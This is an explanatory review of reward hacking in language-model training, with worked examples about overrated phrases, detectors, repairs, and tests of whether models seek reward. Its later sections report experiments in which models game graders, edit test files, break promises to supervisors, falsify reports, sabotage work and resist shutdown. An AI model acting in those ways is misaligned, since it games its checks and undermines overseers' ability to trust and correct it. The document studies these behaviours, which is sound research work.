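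The agent compared early and late answers, guessed at a pattern, counted how often it appeared at a few steps, and then narrowed down the stretch where it became more common. Skipping the middle steps can make the estimated onset far too late. A trial version that used a different language model looked only at the beginning and end of the "empower" run, and dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116.

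An agent can correctly date when hacking began and still misidentify the hack. CHERRL's agent described the "feel free" run as a case of growing length, though it cited the phrase as evidence. When it used a different language model, the agent labeled the same run self-praise. A developer who acted on either label might have fixed the wrong thing. The comparison also doesn't measure false alarms, because every log in it came from a run with hacking. The two CHERRL runs without hacking would have been a useful control.

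Other detectors judge one response at a time. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples from eleven public datasets and asked six language models to rate how likely each response was to be reward hacking. On 5,021 responses, the best model had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning that a randomly chosen hacking response got a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one about 96% of the time.

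One of the benchmark's categories, output style gaming, is close to word-level hacking. In one example, the task is to write a recommendation letter whose score depends partly on how many positive words it contains, and the response is full of superlatives. The two best models classified about 95% of the responses in this category correctly, and the weakest classified 66% correctly. The four strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools than on the other sources.

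These results probably overstate how well the same models would spot "Okay" or "galactic". In the largest dataset the researchers tested, the prompt states the flawed scoring rule, so the detector has a description of what to look for. In ordinary training, nobody writes down that the score favours a word. False alarms also matter more when a habit is still rare. One of the two best models wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses. If a new habit appears in only 0.5% of answers, most of the flagged answers will be clean.

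Some detectors examine the model's internal workings instead of its text. *U-Space* (2026) tested one on 100 pairs of cheating and honest responses, covering 33 cheating methods that included keyword stuffing. The paper reports that the detector misses "exactly the cheats that do not look strange", a group that includes many verbal habits. The test also used prewritten responses, so the model never chose to cheat.

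Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained three small models on varying amounts of School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of language and coding tasks with exploitable scoring rules. Their detector breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features and estimates, token by token, how much that activity resembles that of a model trained only on hacking examples. For models trained on at least some hacking examples, its classifications matched GPT-4o's with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.96. The paper gives no separate result for repeated words. Because the detector learned to distinguish a hacking-trained model from an ordinary one, it may also detect traces of the training data unrelated to hacking.

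*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. It sorts responses into two groups by the similarity of those changes, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which one contains the hacking. The method reached F1 scores of about 80% on code and on logic puzzles, compared with about 10% and 40% for a monitor that read the model's reasoning. The researchers tested it only on mathematics, code and logic, not on wording, and the hacks consisted of using a leaked answer or guessing at multiple-choice questions. The method became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the grouping works best when the two groups are of similar size. A phrase that has spread to almost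 every answer could cause the same difficulty.

For now, counting phrases across checkpoints finds repeated ones better than any detector that checks answers one at a time, and software that can do its own counting comes closest to replacing a person.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give advice about work, using a reward model to score its replies. Staff notice that many replies contain the phrase "let's unpack that". On 1,000 held-out prompts, the reference model uses the phrase in 2 replies and the trained model uses it in 600. Replies have not become longer, and the phrase began to spread during reinforcement learning.

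Staff then take 100 replies without the phrase and add it to a copy of each. The score rises in 85 of the 100 pairs. The average gain is 0.8 points. If the phrase made no difference, about 50 scores would rise, give or take 5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length makes no difference.

An average gain of 0.8 points is large enough to explain the spread. If the KL penalty has a strength of $\beta = 0.12$, then under the formula for the best policy, this gain would multiply the phrase's odds by $e^{0.8/0.12}$, or about 790, raising its share of replies from 0.2% to about 61%. If the average gain had been 0.1 points, the score could still have risen in 85 pairs, but the formula would predict a share of only about 0.5%, and staff would have to look for another cause.

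Finally, 100 readers each compare one pair without knowing what the test is about. Of these, 49 prefer the reply with the phrase and 51 prefer the one without it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.8 points implies that 69% should prefer the reply with the phrase. The readers' result is compatible with a true figure from about 39% to 59%, so the phrase may be slightly helpful or slightly harmful, but it helps less than the score implies. "Let's unpack that" is therefore a high-value token, and its spread is reward hacking in the broad sense. To meet the strict definition, the chatbot's replies as a whole would also have to be worse than before, which staff could check with a held-out judge.

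Different results would have led to different verdicts:

| Pairs in which the phrase raises the score | Readers who prefer the phrase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 49 of 100 | Reward hacking in the broad sense |
| 85 of 100 | 70 of 100 | The score is about right for single replies |
| 85 of 100 | 30 of 100 | Reward hacking, with a phrase that does harm |
| 51 of 100 | 49 of 100 | No sign that the score favours the phrase itself |

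In the second case, staff would still want to know whether regular users tire of the phrase. In the last case, the reward could be encouraging the phrase indirectly, for instance by favouring a chatty tone that comes with it. Staff could check this by rerunning both tests on replies that differ in tone but not in the phrase.

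## Does removing the word remove the problem?

Once tests have identified a high-scoring phrase such as "let's unpack that", the obvious remedy is to stop the model from writing it. If training then continues on the same score and another high-scoring habit replaces the phrase, the fault lies in the scorer, and the phrase was only one way to exploit it. A replacement alone is weaker evidence, because a model that can't use its most likely phrase will use the next most likely one whether or not a score is involved.

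### A penalty for each habit

Baldo and colleagues left their reward model alone and subtracted penalties from its score. The language model that read samples of answers every five steps wrote a description of each fault the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller model then checked every training answer against the current list. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ at step $t$ was

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

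where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties in force, and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer has fault $j$ and 0 otherwise. A habit that raises the reward model's score by less than 0.5 therefore no longer pays.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, same steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
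| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The runs with penalties scored higher on the outside benchmarks and lower with the reward model, as one would expect if the reward model had been overrating the penalised habits. However, the language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded both benchmarks. Two other judges also put the penalised counselling run ahead at the end, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, but only GLM 5.2 judged the stories.

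The effect of a penalty can be narrow. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" at first grew under penalties for other faults just as it had without any penalties. It stopped growing only when a penalty that explicitly covered such openings was added.

At the end of training, the average counselling reply had fewer than two of the 20 listed faults, compared with more than four without penalties. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones, including casual openers and stacked questions, persisted at low rates. This may be partly because group comparison does little to discourage a fault once it has become rare.

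There are also signs of substitution. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or an exercise works. A separate check should have rejected duplicates, so either it missed them or the policy kept producing new forms of explanation that the reward model scored highly. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length lapsed and had to be reinstated at step 45.

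The method requires an extra judging pass over every training answer. It also can't prevent a habit from forming, because it penalises only what has already appeared.

### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies from the training run. The preferred reply in each pair had none of the listed faults and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected reply, to the same prompt, had at least one fault. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original samples and trained a new reward model.

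The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward score kept rising.

A companion run with penalties turned up 15 faults, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20. One is curt replies such as "Night." that end the conversation without warmth, which is almost the opposite of the old padding. Many of the original faults made replies longer, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour short replies. However, at least six of the 15 descriptions closely resemble old faults, and "stacked multi-part questions" appears under the same name in both lists. Retraining therefore seems to have introduced new faults without fully removing the old ones.

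The way the researchers chose the preferred replies may have contributed. They relied partly on the old reward model's score, so a fault that raised this score and that nobody had listed could easily end up in those replies.

### A judge that rejects empty answers

Zhao and colleagues had more success with an AI judge. After their policy collapsed into writing "Thought Process:", they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical example is "we need to find the mode, median, and average." They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

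They then tested the judge on the same ten empty responses as before, none of which were among the new examples.

| Version of the 7B judge | Average rate of acceptance | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on ordinary graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on these plus first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement, and the first sentences removed most of what was left. The repaired judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 with human graders, compared with 0.91 for the version without the extra examples, so the repair did not make it too strict.

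Banning the known openers would have been a poor alternative, because a policy trained against GPT-4o as the judge would have had plenty of substitutes. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for ones similar to three of the openers. GPT-4o accepted one match, "Let's do this step by step.", on 50% of school arithmetic problems, nearly as often as the opener it resembles.

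### Why did one repair generalise?

No experiment has shown why the judge's repair worked on new phrases and the reward model's did not. One plausible reason is that an empty opener is wrong only because it contains no answer, and a judge can learn that rule from twenty thousand examples. A counselling reply can be poor in many ways, and these are often matters of degree. For example, restating a patient's words briefly is good practice, but doing so for three sentences is padding. A reward model that has learned to mark down 20 such faults may still overrate a reply with a different one.

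The difference may also lie in the tests. Zhao and colleagues tried ten fixed phrases on their judge, whereas Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against their reward model, which gave far more chances to expose an error. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judge, so it may have weaknesses that the ten phrases don't reveal. They suggest, for example, studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as remarks about checking the work. Baldo and colleagues did not report whether the retrained reward model gives lower scores to fixed text containing the old faults. Running both kinds of test on both scorers would show how much of the difference comes from the tests.

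### Scoring on part of the rubric

A score based on a rubric is easier to change. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the remaining criteria. This approach fits *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), which treats the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to one fixed rubric.

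Dropout makes the reward for a stock phrase less reliable but doesn't change its average. Under the ten-criterion medical rubric described earlier, the standard sentence about seeing a doctor always adds 0.1. With half the criteria dropped, it adds 0.2 when its criterion is kept and nothing when it isn't, so the average is still 0.1. Yang and colleagues show that dropout adds the most noise when an answer's lead depends on one criterion and less when the answer is better across all the criteria. They offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

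GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the models on separate benchmarks with full rubrics. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.4 on science questions when trained with about half the criteria dropped, and 50.4 with none dropped. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1 and 28.2. Quality still declined after its peak when criteria were dropped, but the science score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

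The medical gains could easily be chance, because almost every result comes from a single run. For a model with 4 billion parameters, dropping half the medical criteria raised the score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a repeat of that run scored 23.1. The science gain for the larger model is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between those two runs.

The method needs no extra judging, but it can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. One of the medical rubrics used in training directly rewards repetition, because it requires two technical terms to appear at least twice each, along with the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

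Overlapping criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same phrase and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### Averaging several reward models

Since different reward models can overrate different words, averaging their scores should dilute the errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, the models shared their pretraining (initial training on general text) and differed only in the random choices made while learning people's preferences. In others, the pretraining differed too.

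The researchers used these scorers to pick the best of several summaries of each Reddit post. A larger reward model then compared the pick with an ordinary summary from the same generator. It rated the pick higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble with varied pretraining.

Averaging the five reward models did not remove the errors they all shared. During reinforcement learning for a chatbot, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, even when the reward models' pretraining varied. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones.

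Averaging several reward models can help developers find the source of a habit. If the habit disappears, it was probably a quirk of one model; otherwise, it more likely comes from something the models share, such as the preference data.

An ensemble changes the score, but it requires training and running several reward models. Varying their pretraining is especially compute-intensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, such as putting several scoring heads on one shared network or averaging the parameters of several reward models. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the less compute-intensive ensembles they reviewed vary only the later training, which was less effective than varying the pretraining in their own tests. They also found that a KL penalty complements an ensemble, though the penalty doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

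### Banning the words themselves

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) suppresses overused phrases without changing any score. It compiles a list of these phrases for each model by comparing the model's stories with human writing. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text.

When a listed phrase appears, their sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely, and picks again. At full strength, this removed every listed phrase without lowering the graded quality of the writing. It also cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000, although most uses would need a much shorter list. The model's parameters stay the same, as they did when OpenAI told its model not to mention goblins, so the phrases return when the sampler is off.

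Paech and colleagues' other method changes the model itself. It collects the points where the sampler stepped in, then trains the model to make the first token of the banned phrase less likely and several alternatives, such as "Nadia" or "Freya" in place of "Elara", more likely. This reduced listed phrases by 83% to 92% in Gemma, and the writing score stayed within about a point of the original 67.8. DPO on the same examples removed slightly less and lowered the score by 5 to 13 points. The new method needs a training run, but the model then writes at full speed. In Llama 3.3 70B, it removed only 66% of listed phrases.

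Neither method would stop a faulty score from rewarding the word again. Suppose suppression cuts a word to 1% of answers, and developers then resume reinforcement learning with the suppressed model as the reference. If the word still earns a bonus of 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then under the formula for the best policy, the word returns to 60% of answers. Keeping the ban during training might only move the reward to a close substitute. Paech and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or related word forms.

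They did not resume reinforcement learning after suppressing the words, so this remains a prediction, but resuming it would be a useful test. If the word or a closely related one spreads again, using it probably still raises the score. If it stays rare, the overuse may have come from another source, such as copied examples, and suppression may be enough.

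## Does the habit show that the model is pursuing reward?

If a suppressed word returns when training resumes, that is evidence about what the scorer rewards, but it doesn't show whether the model is in any sense trying to get a high score.

Suppose a model writes "galactic" in nearly every story. Stories may score higher with the word than without it. Training may have selected the habit for that reason, in which case the word would have stayed rare if it hadn't raised scores. The model may also represent the score, or the grader that produces it, and write "galactic" because it expects a reward.

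Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Adding the word to finished stories shows whether the scorer favours it. Researchers have to change the bonus and train again to show that training selected the habit for that reason. In the CHERRL experiments, which did this, "feel free" spread sooner when its bonus was larger. Neither test shows what the model represents.

The mathematics of training doesn't reveal it either. Soubki and colleagues show that the spread of a trait during reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Its central term is the covariance between a trait and reproductive success, and in training the reward takes the place of reproductive success. Let $w$ be 1 if an answer contains a word and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the share of answers with the word. Then

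$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, R) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards of answers with and without the word. If a bonus $b$ is the only difference between them, this equals $b\,p(1-p)$, the same gradient as in the one-logit model. The formula uses only scores and word counts. It gives the same result for a model that has no concept of a grader and for one that thinks about graders constantly.

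### Reward as a cause, not a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is the best-known argument against assuming that trained models pursue reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

The essay describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that got the trash there, such as recognising trash and moving the arm. The robot may later learn what the button does. But none of the presses followed a decision it made in order to get the button pressed, so training has given it no reason to want that.

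The same reasoning applies to a word. If the model wrote "galactic" because the story was about a fleet in space, training strengthens the association between that topic and the word. This can happen without any reasoning about the scorer.

Turner disputes the common objection that training should produce models that want high scores because it selects for high scores. Turner argues that training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner also points out that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their goal.

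Turner's argument covers only policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, and Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This gap matters for chatbots because a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about graders can therefore occur from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them if they tend to come before high scores.

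### Would thinking about the scorer work better?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a model that understands the world well will usually score higher by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should tend to select the policy that pursues reward. He thought a model would learn to pursue the task instead only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is very hard to achieve.

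Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of a model trained on human feedback, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer people will rate highest.

Overrated words are a good example of such a mismatch. Suppose a scorer favours "galactic" in stories, "Okay" in counselling replies and "empower" in business advice. A model that predicted these preferences would get all three bonuses, and a model that only tried to write well would often miss them. But a model with three separate habits would also get all three, without predicting anything. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect that aiming at the score will score higher than aiming at the task, but not that it will score higher than a habit. Predicting the scorer's preferences has an advantage over habits mainly when those preferences change or the model is given a new kind of prompt.

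Steve Byrnes, who also commented on the essay, took a middle position. He said that if reward and task completion occur together in the early examples, the agent might come to want either or both, and it is hard to predict which. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* relays a broader objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true.

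### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

The most direct experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards doing the task, a model trying to do the task behaves like one trying to get the grader's approval. To tell these apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

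They did this by fine-tuning models on invented news articles, style guides, academic papers and other documents. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two styles swapped. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. The documents described what the grader scored highly and what users preferred, but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

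If $R$ is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks, the gap between the two copies is

$$R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The design only works if the grader's taste conflicts with the users'. In early trials, the documents described only one party's taste, and the models inferred that other parties shared it, so a model that changed its quotation marks could have been trying to please users.

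Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style, comparing the effect of beliefs about the grader with that of beliefs about users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairings. Gaps in pairings without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every belief. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

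A preference for one style of quotation mark over another is close to a verbal habit. It takes almost no effort and doesn't affect whether the program works. The o3 result therefore shows that a model's beliefs about its grader can influence choices as small as a favoured word.

In another test, with more at stake, the researchers required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only with that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

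| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents, so the large gap comes mainly from the drop to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

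The study has important limits. The o3 evidence comes from one training run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the model in unintended ways. And researchers can't use this method to tell whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents didn't work. They had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times before the results were reliable.

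Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they steered the model away from this representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. At least one model therefore represents its grader in a way that affects its behaviour. None of these findings shows that such a representation causes a model to repeat a word.

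### What varied training favours

A word that earns reward in only one kind of task has to compete with strategies that earn it in many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a separate toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

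The one-logit model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that "galactic" starts in 1% of answers and earns a bonus only in story writing, while working out what the grader rewards starts in 0.1% of answers and earns the same bonus in every environment. Counting only updates in environments where each strategy earns the bonus, the rarer one needs about nine times as many to reach 50%. But if training is split evenly among ten environments, only a tenth of the updates reward "galactic", so the general strategy reaches 50% slightly sooner. With 100 environments, it would still get there first if it started in only 0.01% of answers. This calculation assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the others.

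By this reasoning, a narrow training run is a poor place to look for reward-seeking. When a single reward model scores every counselling reply, "Okay" raises the score on all prompts, so the model being trained gains little by reasoning about the grader. Adding more counselling prompts would not change this, but using scorers that reward different things would, because no single word would then raise the score everywhere.

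The spread of "goblin" beyond the Nerdy personality looks like a habit that carried over from the rewarded context, because a model that pursued reward accurately would have used the word only where it was rewarded. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model can pursue reward and still be wrong about what its grader rewards.

Even if a model has an aim in using the word, that aim need not be reward. It might write "galactic" because it expects readers to enjoy it, and that motive would earn the same bonus. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes training as reinforcing both a rewarded behaviour and the motive that produced it. On this view, two models with the same verbal habit could finish training with different motives.

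### Do harmless hacks lead to worse conduct?

Even a harmless habit would matter if it taught the model to cheat in general. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that training on harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can develop into deception. Most of the evidence comes from more obvious cheating than repeating a word.

The closest experiment to word-level hacking is *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned several models on about a thousand examples of low-stakes tasks. In each example, the prompt explains how the answer will be graded and the answer exploits that method, for instance by filling a text with the keywords that the grader counts. The fine-tuned models went on to exploit scoring rules in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions and resisting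 shutdown.

However, the models in that experiment learned by imitating examples in which an assistant openly games a stated rule, so they may have learned to act like an assistant that cheats. A training run that makes "galactic" more common has no such examples, because the prompt doesn't mention that the word raises the score and the story doesn't look like cheating.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, used reinforcement learning instead. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. This is stronger evidence that rewarding hacks can lead to worse conduct. But because the researchers supplied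 information about cheating and chose vulnerable tasks, the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Opening a reply with "Okay" is also not plainly against the purpose of the task in the way that fooling a program's tests is.

Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The researchers measured how much each model sided with the grader on a harmless style choice: whether to build lists with a compact expression or a loop.

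| Model | Gap before hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model in particular seems to have learned something broader than one trick. But Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from a narrow hack, such as always skipping difficult tests, which a model could learn without any general tendency to seek high scores from its grader. Most verbal habits look like narrow hacks.

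How the model understands the hack may matter more than the hack itself. Inoculation prompting is a technique in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that using it counts as following instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the hack from leading to worse conduct, although undesirable effects can remain. If hacks lead to worse conduct because they are disapproved of, a verbal habit that nobody has forbidden should be less dangerous than cheating on tests. Puria doubts that developers can yet tell whether the technique works as intended. It might strengthen reward-seeking and only limit it to the kinds of tasks where developers used the prompt.

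None of these experiments trained a model on a rewarded word alone and then tested its broader behavior. CHERRL's "empower" and "feel free" models would suit this test, with the model trained without a bonus as the control.

### A test for reflexes and aims

When a model learns that the grader's preferences have changed, it should stop writing the word if it was aiming for the grader's approval, but keep writing it if it was doing so by reflex. The method of Højmark and colleagues could test this directly.

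The advice chatbot from the earlier example used "let's unpack that" in 60% of its replies. Researchers could train one copy of it on documents in which the grader likes the phrase and users dislike it, and another on documents with those preferences reversed. The table gives invented results for three possible models. The gap is in log-odds, which Højmark and colleagues also use, because a difference in percentages can look small when a phrase is already very common or very rare.

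| Explanation of the habit | Grader likes it, users dislike it | Grader dislikes it, users like it | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 62% | 58% | 0.2 |
| Aim at the grader's approval | 85% | 12% | 3.7 |
| Aim at pleasing users | 12% | 85% | −3.7 |

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader now prefers would take less work, but the result would be harder to interpret. The model might drop the phrase only because it took the statement as an instruction. It might also recognise that it was being tested. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users.

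The test would be stricter with a phrase that has never earned a reward, such as "let's map this out". If the model starts using the phrase when the documents say that the grader likes it, past rewards for that phrase can't explain the change. If the model does so even when the documents also say that users dislike the phrase, it is most likely acting on its belief about the grader.

A small gap would be weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the new fact without recalling it while writing. To check for this, researchers should ask the model directly what the grader likes and see whether its reasoning mentions the fact. They should also run the test on the reference model, since a model can favour the grader before the training in question, as the unmodified gpt-oss-120b did by 33 points. The test should use the kinds of prompts on which the phrase appears, because a model that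 tracks its grader when writing code may not do so when giving advice.
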